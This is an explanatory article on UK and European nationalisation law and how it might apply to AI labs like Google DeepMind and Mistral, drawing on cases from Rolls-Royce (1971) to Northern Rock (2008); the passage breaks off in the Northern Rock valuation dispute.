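# Nationalisation law in the United Kingdom and Europe, and how it would apply to AI labs

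## What nationalisation means and what an AI lab consists of

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company, or its business, into state ownership, by agreement or compulsion. European governments have nationalised coal mines, railways, banks, steelworks and an aircraft-engine maker, sometimes to carry out a party's programme and sometimes because the firm was about to fail. In July 2026, the British government nationalised British Steel, taking it from its Chinese owner, Jingye. Expropriation is the broader legal term for a state's compulsory taking of property. It covers nationalisation against the owner's will, and also the compulsory purchase of a house to make way for a new road.

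People have discussed nationalising an AI lab, a company whose main work is training AI models, since at least 2018. That year, the British investor Ian Hogarth asked in his essay "AI Nationalism" whether the UK should have blocked Google's purchase of the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and whether it might still buy DeepMind from Google and make it independent. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, quotes the passage in a history of British AI policy but is more sceptical of the idea behind it, arguing that talk of an AI "arms race" has misdirected that policy. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford drew up for ministers, shares Hogarth's concern and presents a national stake in advanced AI as protection against having major decisions made abroad. However, it proposes public computing power, training and support for domestic companies rather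 than a buyout.

### The kinds of taking

When the state buys a company by agreement, the owner can refuse to sell, and ordinary contract law governs the sale. The Ministry of Defence bought Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes heavy steel parts for submarines, this way in 2021. Governments often try to agree a purchase before they turn to compulsion. Hansard's *British Steel* (2026) records the business minister Blair McDougall telling MPs on 16 July that the government had sought a commercial deal with Jingye but had given up because it did not expect value for the taxpayer.

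A compulsory share transfer moves a company's shares to the state and leaves its contracts, debts and property with the company. The Companies Act 2006 gives private bidders a similar power in takeovers, where a bidder that has acquired 90 per cent of the shares it bid for can make the remaining shareholders sell. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to transfer the shares of Northern Rock, a failing bank, to the state. After a share transfer the company has the same staff, leases and lawsuits, and the state bears the risk of whatever is wrong with it. Some contracts let the other party terminate when ownership changes, so the statute may need to override those clauses.

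This works because shareholders do not own what their company owns. A landowner named Macaura sold the timber on his estate to a company whose shares he controlled, then insured the timber in his own name. When it burned, he claimed on the insurance. In 1925 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim because the timber belonged to the company and he had no insurable interest in it.

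A compulsory property transfer moves chosen assets, rights and liabilities out of a company to a state-owned one. A government can take a factory and leave an old debt behind, while the former owner keeps its shares in a company that has lost some or all of its business. This takes drafting work, because the legal instrument has to identify what moves. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* refers in its long title to the transfer of a steel company's securities and to the transfer of its property, rights and liabilities. Ministers chose a property transfer for British Steel. They made the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* on 15 July 2026, the date of the Act, and the UK Parliament's record shows the regulations in force the next day.

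Requisition is the compulsory, usually temporary, use or seizure of particular property or services in an emergency. In 1982 the British government requisitioned the cruise ship *Canberra* to carry troops to the Falkland Islands, then returned it to its owner, P&O. In an AI company, the obvious candidate for requisition would be a data centre.

Regulation leaves ownership unchanged, even when it gives the state extensive control. A hygiene inspector can close a restaurant's kitchen, but the restaurateur still owns the restaurant and can sell it. The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, which received royal assent on 12 April 2025, let ministers direct how a steelmaker used its plant, according to the Department for Business and Trade's explanatory notes. AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days* reported that Jingye still owned British Steel fifteen months later.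 If control leaves the owner with nothing of value, a court may treat it as a taking even though the owner keeps legal title, and parties regularly litigate where that line falls.

### Which courts can stop a legislature

In the United Kingdom, an Act of Parliament is the highest form of domestic law. Parliament can pass an Act on any subject, and no British court can strike it down. Lawyers call this parliamentary sovereignty. Parliament can therefore authorise the state to take any company on any terms, including without compensation.

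The Burmah Oil case shows how far the principle reaches. In 1942 British forces destroyed the company's oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the Crown owed compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to such compensation for past as well as future cases, so the company lost its entitlement.

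Ministers have no such immunity. They can act only within the powers the law gives them, and a court can quash an order or regulation that exceeds those powers or follows an unfair procedure. A modern nationalisation Act tends to leave the taking itself to ministers. The steel Act of 2026 did this by empowering the Secretary of State to make regulations, and its title names no company. An owner facing nationalisation under such an Act can challenge the minister's decision in court, though not the Act itself.

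France and Germany have written constitutions, and each has a court that can block or strike down a statute. The French constitution of 1958 requires the rules on nationalising companies to be set by statute. Sixty members of either house can refer a bill to the Constitutional Council before it becomes law, and since 2010 a party to a lawsuit can also challenge a statute already in force. The Council applies the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which allows the state to take property only for a public necessity and with just compensation paid in advance. Germany's Basic Law allows expropriation only for the public good, and the statute authorising it must itself specify the kind and extent of compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court can declare the statute void if it does not.

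So an owner in France or Germany can argue that the nationalisation law is invalid, but an owner in the United Kingdom cannot argue this about an Act of Parliament.

All three countries have also signed the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 1 of Protocol 1 to that treaty protects the property of companies as well as people. A state that takes property must act in the public interest and according to law. It must also strike what the European Court of Human Rights calls a fair balance between the public and the owner, which usually means paying compensation. The court can find that a state broke the Convention and order it to pay the owner, but it cannot annul a national statute. British courts apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998, and the most they can do to an Act of Parliament that breaches it is declare the Act incompatible, which leaves it in force until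 Parliament changes it. The Convention therefore gives Britain a limit on taking property without compensation that its domestic constitutional law lacks, though this limit works through orders to pay and political embarrassment.

### What an AI lab consists of

To train a model, a lab runs large amounts of data through a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program gradually adjusts a very long list of numbers until the model's answers become useful. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres, is needed for training and for every later use. Hogarth's essay and the Action Plan give similar accounts of what the work needs: compute, data and talented people. A lawyer drafting a nationalisation measure would need a longer list that also notes which items English law treats as property.

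| Item | What it is | Property in English law? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Units of ownership in the company, usually with votes and a claim on profits | Yes, under the Companies Act 2006 |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces | Doubtful for the numbers themselves; yes for the disks that hold them |
| Code | The programs that train and run the models | Yes, through copyright |
| Data | Text, images, records and human feedback for training | In part, through copyright and database right; much of it belongs to outsiders |
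| Compute | Chips, buildings and power connections | Yes if the lab owns them; rented capacity is a contract |
| Contracts | Chip orders, cloud rental, data licences, customer agreements | The rights, yes; the duties, no |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and managers | No |

Model weights are hard to classify as property. English courts have long declined to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an examination paper in advance, intending to return it after reading it. The court held that he had not stolen the information because information was not property that could be stolen. Weights resemble the contents of that paper, since copying them leaves the original in place. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional legal categories, but it left the courts to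 decide which things qualify. The reform was aimed mainly at crypto-tokens, which only one person at a time can control, whereas copies of the same weights can exist in many places at once.

In practice a lab relies on secrecy, backed by the law of confidence and the rules on trade secrets. Copyright may help, but it is uncertain whether it covers numbers that no person composed. Parliament could still order a company to hand over its weights and delete its own copies. But a statute transferring "all property" might miss the weights, which are the lab's most valuable asset, so a careful drafter would name them expressly. Doubts about whether weights are property in domestic law would not settle whether compensation is due, because the Strasbourg court gives the Convention's word "possessions" its own, wider meaning, which includes patents, trade marks and business goodwill.

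Compute raises the simpler questions of who owns it and where it is. The Action Plan divides Britain's supply into three kinds. The public sector owns or allocates sovereign compute, private firms own and run domestic compute inside the country, and Britain gets access to international compute through agreements with partner states. A lab that rents its machines has only a contract with the landlord or cloud company. Its rights under that contract are property, but it ordinarily cannot transfer its duties without the other party's consent. A share transfer avoids this problem because the lab remains the party to the contract. A property transfer needs a statutory provision that overrides the consent requirement, and a foreign court may not give effect to it.

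A state that nationalises an AI lab cannot take its staff. In 1940 the House of Lords ruled on the case of Nokes, a miner whose employer's business had been transferred to another colliery company by court order. The judges held that his contract of employment had not transferred with the business, because a free worker has the right to choose his employer. Under regulations made in 2006, employees now transfer automatically when a business changes hands, but any employee may object, and the employment then ends. Researchers with offers from rival labs could also resign.

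### Who owns Google DeepMind and Mistral

DeepMind began as an independent London company, incorporated on 23 September 2010 according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million, according to press reports of the time. The AI Now Institute notes that DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for accepting. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Californian research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

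Google DeepMind is therefore the name of a business that spans two continents, and the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is one part of it. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, that company belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Google LLC is further up the chain of ownership, and Alphabet Inc., a Delaware corporation according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, is at the top. DeepMind Technologies' turnover in 2024 was £1,325 million, all of it payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development. Other Alphabet companies also employ its entire workforce. Its fixed assets came to £1.3 million, and nearly everything else on its balance sheet was money due to it. The state might therefore gain rather little by taking over the company's shares.

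The description "UK-based" also needs care. In January 2025, the Action Plan counted Google DeepMind's headquarters among London's strengths. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved there that year. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up daily management to become chairman and stayed in London, which Google still calls an important hub.

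Mistral is a French company, launched in 2023, with outside investors and no corporate parent. In September 2026, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so the new money bought at most about a seventh of the company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round. The American investors include NVIDIA and the venture firm a16z. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which had led the previous round, invested again. Mistral did not publish the size of anyone's stake.

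Some of the money in Mistral's €3bn round is public. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part as an existing shareholder, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part as a new one. The Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the investment firm EQT, co-led the round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, identifies the fund as the European Commission's. If the French government nationalised all of Mistral, it would therefore be taking shares from Bpifrance and Luxembourg, among others.

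Before taking either business, a government would have to establish whether it was acting under a new statute, under an existing emergency power or simply as a buyer. It would also have to decide what to take, since the shares of a British subsidiary, a copy of the weights and a data hall full of chips are very different acquisitions. The price would have to be settled too. McDougall told MPs that an independent valuer would assess what Jingye was due for British Steel and that it could be owed nothing, whereas investors have just valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. The former owners would seek a review of the result from a national court, the European Court of Human Rights or, for some foreign investors, an international tribunal.

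## How Britain bought or took companies before 2008

Before 2008, British governments acquired businesses by negotiating a purchase, serving notices on owners, or passing Acts that transferred shares to the state on a fixed day. When the government bought Rolls-Royce's aero-engine business in 1971, Parliament passed the law in under a fortnight, but the argument over the price took more than two years.

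### Rolls-Royce, 1971

Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, to the American aircraft maker Lockheed at a price that turned out to be far too low. In 1969 the government had promised £47 million towards an estimated launch cost of £65 million, but by late summer 1970 the estimate had risen to £135 million. Frederick Corfield, the Minister of Aviation Supply, told MPs that each engine would cost £110,000 more to make than Lockheed had agreed to pay (Hansard, 1971). The government had offered another £42 million, subject to a check by independent accountants, but never paid it because the directors gave up on the engine before the accountants had finished.

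On 4 February 1971 the board asked the trustees for its secured lenders to appoint a receiver, who takes control of a failing company's assets and sells them to repay those lenders. The directors feared that trading any longer would break the law against defrauding creditors. Rupert Nicholson, an accountant at Peat Marwick Mitchell, became the receiver. Corfield announced the same day that the government would buy whatever parts of the aero-engine, marine and industrial turbine divisions were essential to Britain's defence, to its joint projects with other countries, and to foreign air forces and civil airlines.

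Ministers presented a bill on 8 February. The Commons debated it on the 11th, the Lords took all its stages on the 15th, and it became law on the 17th as the *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971*. Its only substantive section lets a minister, with the Treasury's approval, spend public money on acquiring "any part of the undertaking and assets" of Rolls-Royce or its subsidiaries, and on running what the Crown acquires. This includes buying shares in a new company set up for the purpose, or lending to it. The section also lifts a restriction in an earlier Act on ministers producing civil aircraft. The Act does not set a price, list the assets or oblige the receiver to sell. Corfield explained at second reading that the price would be negotiated because the bill contained no compulsory powers (Hansard, 1971).

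The government needed an Act to authorise the spending. The Crown can agree to buy a business much as a private person can, but it cannot pay without Parliament's authority, and by convention a large, continuing spending commitment needs its own Act.

Ministers deliberately left the assets undefined. Corfield said that listing them would take long, close study, and that a hurried list might miss something essential. An opposition MP asked whether ministers wanted a blank cheque. A government buying an AI lab at similar speed would also find it hard to list the assets, since few people outside the lab could say which code, data and hardware its models depend on.

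The government also avoided liability under the Lockheed contract by buying assets rather than the company. When one MP reminded Corfield that he had suggested nationalising the company before Christmas, Corfield replied that whoever took it over then would have faced all the contract's penalties, which nobody could quantify, and that this was "about the most expensive thing one could do". The receiver declined to continue the contract, and Lockheed became another creditor of the old company. The government covered the receiver's costs for up to four weeks so that work on the RB211 could continue while ministers talked to Lockheed. Lockheed later agreed to pay more for the engine under a new contract.

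Smaller suppliers had no such bargaining power. MPs from both sides spent much of the debate asking what would happen to subcontractors who had delivered parts and now ranked as ordinary creditors. Some of those firms had to decide within days whether they could lawfully keep trading. One MP pressed Corfield to commit to a going-concern price instead of a break-up price, so that the suppliers' directors could count on getting some of their money, but Corfield would not.

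The buyer was Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd, a new company that ministers registered on 23 February. It was an ordinary limited company with the government as its only shareholder. Corfield preferred this form to the public corporations that earlier governments had set up to run nationalised industries, partly because the state could later sell shares in the company or merge it with a European engine maker. Ministers dealt with the patents separately. Corfield told MPs in October that the government itself now owned all the engine design patents that Rolls-Royce had held on 2 March (Hansard, 1971). The receiver had required the government to provide, free of charge, any patents needed to run the parts of Rolls-Royce that the state company did not buy (Hansard, 1972).

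### What the state paid, and who received it

The receiver, the state company and the ministry signed heads of agreement, a short contract setting out the main terms, on 17 March 1971. According to Hansard (1971), the parties would negotiate a fair price, and if they failed, an expert would set a binding one. The state therefore took over the business before the price was settled. By April 1972 the talks had failed and the decision had passed to the expert, an accountant named W. E. Parker. In January 1973 the MP Phillip Whitehead cited press reports that the receiver's side wanted about £170 million and that the state company had offered a quarter of that (Hansard, 1973).

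They settled in late June 1973, partway through the expert's hearing. Hansard (1973) gives the figure as £87.5 million, of which the state company had already paid £30 million. That was reportedly about half what the receiver had asked and twice what the company had offered. The sum also settled many other claims between the two sides, so it does not show the value of the business alone. Parker considered the price reasonable and fair to both sides. The government then lent the state company about £62.3 million to pay the balance.

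Shareholders did better than expected in February 1971, when the directors thought the losses would exceed the company's tangible assets. Accountancy Age's *Obituary* of Nicholson reports that the receivership raised £350 million in all and that 80,000 shareholders eventually received 64.5p a share. Shareholders are paid last in an insolvency, which implies that the creditors had already received what they were owed. Much of the money came from outside the government. Nicholson sold the other divisions separately and floated the car business, Rolls-Royce Motors, on the stock market in 1973. The obituary also claims that none of the 80,000 employees lost their jobs, which is hard to believe because the board had warned of substantial redundancies on the first day.

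The Rolls-Royce method worked because the owner was insolvent and the receiver had a duty to sell. But Alphabet does not need to sell Google DeepMind, and if an Act only authorised spending, Alphabet could refuse any offer.

### Privatisation and the special share

The state kept Rolls-Royce for sixteen years. From February 1973, successive governments assured the company's creditors that the state would see them paid if the company went into liquidation, so in practice its limited liability did not protect the taxpayer. In April 1987 the Thatcher government offered the shares to the public at £1.70 each, which valued the company at £1,362.5 million, according to Hansard (1987). The state earned less than a fifteenfold return on its £87.5 million, because prices had risen several times over and it had since put in more money. This included a final purchase of new shares, at the time of the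 sale, to clear the company's net borrowings.

The government kept one special share, also called a golden share, which carries vetoes over the company's ownership and some of its decisions. Paul Channon, the trade secretary, set out the terms in December 1986 (Hansard, 1986). Foreigners could hold no more than 15 per cent of the shares between them. The company needed the government's consent to dispose of more than a quarter of its assets, or of significant assets used in its nuclear business. The chairman, the managing director and at least three-quarters of the board had to be British citizens. Until 1989, no single shareholder of any nationality could hold more than 15 per cent.

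The share still exists, though its terms are looser. Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a 15 per cent limit that now applies to each foreign shareholder separately, so foreign investors together can own most of the company. The company still needs the government's consent to sell all or a material part of the nuclear propulsion business, or of the group's assets as a whole. The share has a face value of £1 and carries no vote or dividend.

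A government worried about a foreign takeover of an AI lab might find a special share attractive, since it costs almost nothing to hold. But the share would give it only a veto. In 1996 ministers told MPs that special shares did not allow the government to interfere in the day-to-day running of a privatised business (Hansard, 1996). The government could use a special share in an AI lab to block its sale to a foreign buyer, but not to make the lab hold back a dangerous model or give the armed forces access to one. The Thatcher government could write a special share into Rolls-Royce's constitution because the state owned the whole company at the time. To put one into a private company, ministers need either the shareholders' agreement or an Act of Parliament.

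### Power Jets, 1944

Power Jets resembled an AI lab more than Rolls-Royce did, because most of its value was in a small team and its designs. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. He founded the company in 1936 with two former RAF officers, Rolf Dudley-Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, and money from private investors. Britain's first jet aircraft flew in May 1941 with a Power Jets engine. By then the government was paying for nearly all the company's work. It later built the company a factory at Whetstone in Leicestershire, but the large production contracts went to established manufacturers.

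In 1943 Whittle proposed to Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, that the state take over the whole jet engine industry. He thought it unfair that private investors had carried the early risk while other firms got the orders. Cripps decided to take over only Power Jets. He told its directors that the Treasury would pay no more than £100,000, then raised the offer to £135,500 and refused arbitration. The directors reluctantly accepted, and the two sides agreed final terms on 28 March 1944.

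The directors could legally have refused this purchase, but the buyer was their only important customer and owned their factory. Ministers also had compulsory powers they could have used. The year before, a wartime regulation had allowed them to take the shares of the aircraft maker Short Brothers. A government today would have less of this leverage over Google DeepMind, whose British company earns its income from the rest of Alphabet.

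Dudley-Williams and Tinling each received nearly £47,000. Whittle had offered to surrender his own shares when he thought the state would take over the whole industry, and the ministry gave him £10,000. In 1948 a royal commission that rewarded inventors awarded him £100,000.

The team broke up soon after the purchase. The ministry combined Power Jets with the gas turbine researchers of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory. Private engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor, and the government decided that the combined organisation should do research and leave the design and manufacture of engines to industry. Whittle resigned from the board in January 1946. Sixteen of the company's engineers also resigned when its work passed to a new National Gas Turbine Establishment that year. The state kept the patents and test equipment but lost many of the people who knew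 how to use them to build an engine.

Those engineers stayed when the company changed owner in 1944, but left when the government took away the work they wanted to do. Researchers at a nationalised AI lab might likewise accept the state as an employer but leave if it stopped them training new models.

### The Atomic Energy Act 1946

Atomic energy was not yet an industry in 1946. Britain's wartime atomic research had taken place in universities, government laboratories and firms such as Imperial Chemical Industries, so the state had no single company to buy. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law that November, instead let the Minister of Supply acquire particular things by serving a written notice on the person who had them.

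The minister could take any "prescribed substance", which the Act defined as uranium, thorium, plutonium, neptunium, their compounds, and anything else he named by order because it could be useful for atomic energy. He could also take minerals that could yield such a substance, and acquire the right to mine them. He could take equipment designed or adapted for producing, using or researching atomic energy. Owners could object and obtain a hearing. They were entitled to compensation, which an arbitrator would set if the two sides could not agree.

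Contracts needed different treatment because they involve another party. The Act let the minister take over one side of a contract concerning atomic energy. If a company was due to receive uranium ore, for instance, the supplier could be required to deliver it to the government instead. The power did not cover contracts for personal services, so the minister could take a laboratory's equipment and supply contracts but could not make its physicists work for him. Six years earlier, the House of Lords had given the miner Nokes similar protection.

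For inventions, the Act relied on secrecy and on the Crown's right to use a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. Owners kept their patents. The patent office had to tell the minister about applications concerning atomic energy and could restrict their publication. Other sections made it an offence to pass on information about atomic plant without permission, and let the minister ban unlicensed production of atomic energy.

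An AI statute modelled on the 1946 Act could let the state acquire compute, as that Act let it acquire plant, and take over a lab's chip orders or data-centre leases. A lab could copy its model weights before handing them over, so for weights the Act's secrecy provisions would be a better guide than its power to acquire materials.

### The aircraft and shipbuilding companies, 1977

In 1974 the Labour government announced that it would nationalise most of the aircraft and shipbuilding industries, though many of the owners did not want to sell. The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* created two public corporations, British Aerospace and British Shipbuilders, to receive the companies' shares.

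The Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977 works mainly by vesting, in which the law itself changes who owns something. Under section 19, all the securities of the aircraft companies listed in the Act vested in British Aerospace on the day fixed for that industry, 29 April 1977. Those of the listed shipbuilders vested in British Shipbuilders on 1 July. Nobody had to sign a share transfer, so a shareholder could not delay the change by refusing. The shares passed "free from all trusts and incumbrances", so a bank holding some of them as security for a loan lost that security.

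The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* applied to a company if a schedule named it and it had met certain conditions on a date in 1974, 31 July for shipbuilders and 29 October for aircraft makers. Owners therefore had well over two years to remove whatever they could. To counter this, the Act restricted dividends, provided for the recovery of assets that owners had transferred, and let the state disclaim onerous deals made in the interval. Section 20 moved certain assets into a nationalised company from other companies in the same private group. A bill to nationalise DeepMind Technologies would need a broad version of that section to cover assets held by the rest of Alphabet. Change-of-control clauses can also involve large sums. Rolls-Royce, for example, has borrowing facilities of £4.4 billion whose terms may require early repayment if control of the company changes.

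The former owners received government stock instead of cash, and an arbitration tribunal could settle disputes about the amount. Several owners later challenged the compensation formula at the European Court of Human Rights, but *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* records that they did not contest the principle of nationalisation.

### The hybrid bill problem

Parliament nearly failed to pass the 1977 Act because of its procedural rules for hybrid bills, which most MPs had given little thought to. A hybrid bill applies generally but treats some private interests differently from others of the same kind. Officials called examiners first check whether the bill complies with the rules for private legislation. The owners of the affected interests may then petition against it, and a select committee hears their lawyers and witnesses, somewhat as a court would. This can take a long time.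 The hybrid bill for the first phase of the High Speed 2 railway took more than three years to become law.

In May 1976 a Conservative MP, Robin Maxwell-Hyslop, argued that the aircraft and shipbuilding bill was hybrid. Marathon, which made oil-drilling rigs at Clydebank, met the bill's conditions for a shipbuilding company, but the bill left it out. The Speaker agreed that on the face of it the bill was hybrid. To avoid the petitioning process, ministers asked the Commons to vote that the rules for hybrid bills should not apply. On 27 May the Commons tied 303 to 303 on an opposition amendment, and the Speaker's casting vote defeated it. The government then won its own motion by one vote. Conservatives accused a Labour MP of voting after agreeing to stay away to balance an absent opponent. The government held the vote again in June and won.

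That vote applied only to the Commons. The House of Lords, where Labour had no majority, objected to nationalising ship repairers, and the bill ran out of time when the session ended in November. Ministers reintroduced it, and the Lords' examiners found it hybrid. The government dropped the ship-repairing companies from the bill to avoid a committee stage that could have lasted months. The bill became law on 17 March 1977, ten months after the Speaker's ruling.

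A bill to nationalise one named company has this problem because it takes that company's shares and leaves its competitors' alone. In 1945 and 1946, Parliament treated the bills that nationalised the Bank of England and the telegraph company Cable and Wireless as hybrid. The Rolls-Royce bill also named one company, but it passed in days and took nothing from an unwilling owner. A bill to take DeepMind Technologies by name would probably entitle Google to petition against it, and could give the company months to move people and copies of its weights out of the country.

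A government with secure majorities in both Houses could vote to set the rules aside. Governments rarely have a secure majority in the Lords, so it is safer for the bill to describe a class of company and give ministers the power to acquire any company in that class. Ministers then choose the company by order or regulation. Parliament did this for banks when it legislated to take over Northern Rock, and again for steelmakers in 2026. The description has to be relevant to the bill's purpose, and the bill has to cover every company that fits the description, or it may face the objection that Maxwell-Hyslop raised. "Companies that have trained a model using more than a stated amount of computing" would be more likely to pass that test than "AI companies with headquarters at King's Cross".

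## Northern Rock and the power to transfer a bank

In February 2008 Parliament gave the Treasury power to take over any British bank, and the Treasury used it within hours on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England. The former shareholders received nothing for their shares and lost every court challenge they brought.

### The run on the bank

Northern Rock was a building society until it became a listed bank in 1997. By 2007 it was the country's fifth largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor. Most British banks funded their mortgages mainly with savers' deposits, but Northern Rock relied far more on short-term loans from other financial institutions and on selling bonds backed by its mortgages. In August 2007 losses on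 American mortgages made lenders nervous, and both sources of money dried up.

The bank's assets were still worth more than its debts on paper, so it was solvent in the sense bankers use. But it did not have the cash to pay those debts as they fell due, which is enough to make a company insolvent under the Insolvency Act. The shareholders' later lawsuits were largely about which of these two facts should determine the price.

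The Bank of England agreed to act as Northern Rock's lender of last resort, which means that, to protect the financial system, it lends to a bank that cannot borrow elsewhere. The BBC reported this on the evening of 13 September 2007, before any official announcement. Savers queued outside the branches and had withdrawn about £4.45 billion by 17 September, nearly a fifth of Northern Rock's retail deposits, according to the High Court's judgment in *SRM Global Master Fund Lp & Ors* (2009). On 17 September the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised to guarantee all existing deposits. Northern Rock had almost used up the Bank's first loan by 9 October, so the Bank lent more, at a premium rate of interest and with all the company's assets as security. The Bank could demand repayment at any time. By the end of the year it had lent about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29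 billion of the company's debts.

The state now carried most of the risk but did not run the company. Treasury lawyers warned against acting as a shadow director, meaning someone outside the board whose instructions the board follows and who can therefore take on a director's legal liabilities. Northern Rock kept offering mortgages of up to 125 per cent of a property's value. It lent more than £1.8 billion on these terms between September and February, although the National Audit Office notes that the bank had promised about £1 billion of this before the rescue.

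### The failed bids

If the Treasury had let Northern Rock fail, savers would have waited months for their money, because the law then treated them like any other company's creditors. The Treasury estimated that it might itself lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. It also considered winding the business down, but the bank closed accounts by hand and expected to need up to 12 weeks to repay everyone, with mistakes in a quarter of cases.

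Ministers wanted a private buyer, but no existing statute allowed public ownership, so in September 2007 they also had officials start work on it as a contingency. Northern Rock ran the sale itself, with three sets of financial advisers, and bidders told the auditors that the process was confused. In November the bank chose to pursue talks with a consortium led by Virgin, but the consortium then could not raise the money. In January 2008 the Treasury offered to guarantee up to £27 billion of bonds to help a buyer, and received two detailed bids, one from Virgin and one from the bank's management.

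The Treasury calculated that either bid would need a public subsidy of £1.9 billion to £2.2 billion, compared with £1.3 billion if the state owned the bank for three years. The comparison depended heavily on a forecast that the state could later sell the bank for £1.2 billion. Darling also objected to how the bidders would divide any gains. Under Virgin's plan, taxpayers would have shared the profit only if the business became worth at least £2.7 billion to its investors. He could not wait for better offers, because the European Commission, which polices state subsidies, wanted a restructuring or liquidation plan by 17 March.

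On 21 January, while the bidding was still open, the Treasury published the terms on which it would nationalise. An independent valuer would set the compensation, and shareholders would get nothing for value that depended on taxpayers' support. Two hedge funds kept buying shares after this, which later damaged their case.

### An Act in four days

Darling announced the nationalisation on Sunday 17 February. The bill became law on Thursday 21 February, the Treasury made its order the same day, and ownership of the shares passed at the start of 22 February.

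The UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* (2008) applied to any British company whose business was taking deposits, and does not mention Northern Rock. It let the Treasury transfer either the company's shares and other securities or its property, rights and liabilities. The Treasury could do this if it considered a transfer desirable to prevent a serious threat to the stability of the financial system, or to protect the public interest where it had already given the bank financial assistance for the sake of stability. The power to begin a takeover lasted one year.

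Both tests depended on the Treasury's own judgment, which a court could not simply replace with its own. *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (HM Treasury, 2008) relied only on the public-interest purpose, so ministers did not have to show that leaving the shares where they were in February 2008 would put the financial system in serious danger. They only needed to have supported the bank and to think a transfer would protect the public interest.

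The Act avoided several of the delays that had held up the aircraft and shipbuilding bill. A transfer order took effect without a prior vote, though either House could annul it afterwards. The order setting up a compensation scheme needed approval from both Houses. Members might have objected that this order was hybrid because it would apply to a single bank, so the Act required both Houses to treat it as if it were not. The Act also allowed a transfer order to cancel transactions made after the Treasury had published its intention to take over the bank.

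The order transferred all the shares to the Treasury Solicitor, the government's senior legal official, who held them on the Treasury's behalf. As in 1977, the shares passed free of other people's claims, and no shareholder had to sign. Northern Rock had the same savers, borrowers and debts when it opened the next morning. The order also cancelled employees' rights to receive shares, let the Treasury appoint and dismiss directors, and stopped other parties from using the takeover to trigger certain rights under their contracts.

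Ministers used the Act again that September on Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender. They took its shares but transferred its branches and savings accounts to Abbey, which belonged to the Spanish bank Santander. An order transferring property could include rights that the company's contracts did not allow it to assign. It could also cover property abroad and require the bank to take any steps needed under foreign law to complete the transfer.

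### How a solvent bank came to be worth nothing

The compensation was to equal the value of the shares immediately before the transfer. The Treasury appointed the valuer after consulting the accountants' professional body. It could remove him only for incapacity or serious misbehaviour, but he did not choose the assumptions he worked from.

The Act required him to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial assistance and would give no more, apart from the Bank's ordinary market lending. HM Treasury's *Northern Rock plc Compensation Scheme Order 2008* also required him to treat the company as unable to continue as a going concern and as in administration, a procedure in which an insolvency specialist takes control of a failing company. Both sides in the later court case agreed that these extra assumptions made no difference, because Northern Rock could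 not have survived without state support.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this affects a balance sheet. A bank has mortgages valued in its accounts at £100 million (their book value). It owes £25 million to the state and £70 million to everyone else, which leaves £5 million for its shareholders. The valuer must assume that the bank has repaid the state. To do so, the bank has to sell mortgages quickly, and buyers will pay only 80p for each pound of book value, so raising £25 million uses up mortgages with a book value of £31.25 million.

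| | With state support | After repaying the state |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages at book value | £100m | £68.75m |
| Owed to the state | £25m | nil |
| Owed to others | £70m | £70m |
| Left for shareholders | £5m | £1.25m short |

Shareholders do not have to make up the shortfall, so their shares are worth nothing. Even if the administrator then collects every remaining mortgage in full, he cannot pay the other creditors in full. If he also has to sell those mortgages at 80p in the pound, he raises £55 million to meet debts of £70 million. In this example the shareholders lose everything once the price in the first sale falls to about 83p, a discount of about a sixth.

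The result depends on what "withdrawn" means. Andrew Caldwell, whom the Treasury appointed as valuer in September 2008, took it to mean that Northern Rock had sold assets and repaid its public support in full just before nationalisation. In March 2010 he valued the shares at nil, and he reached the same figure in October after some shareholders asked him to reconsider.

More than 440 former shareholders then challenged the valuation before a tribunal, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011). Harbinger Capital Partners, an investment firm with a large interest in the bank's preference shares, made nearly all the arguments. It argued that the valuer should assume the bank had repaid the loan with assets at their book value. In the example, the bank would hand over £25 million of mortgages, keep £75 million against debts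 of £70 million, and still have £5 million for its shareholders. Alternatively, Harbinger argued, the valuer should assume that the Bank of England had demanded repayment but not yet received it, so there would have been no hurried sale before the valuation date.

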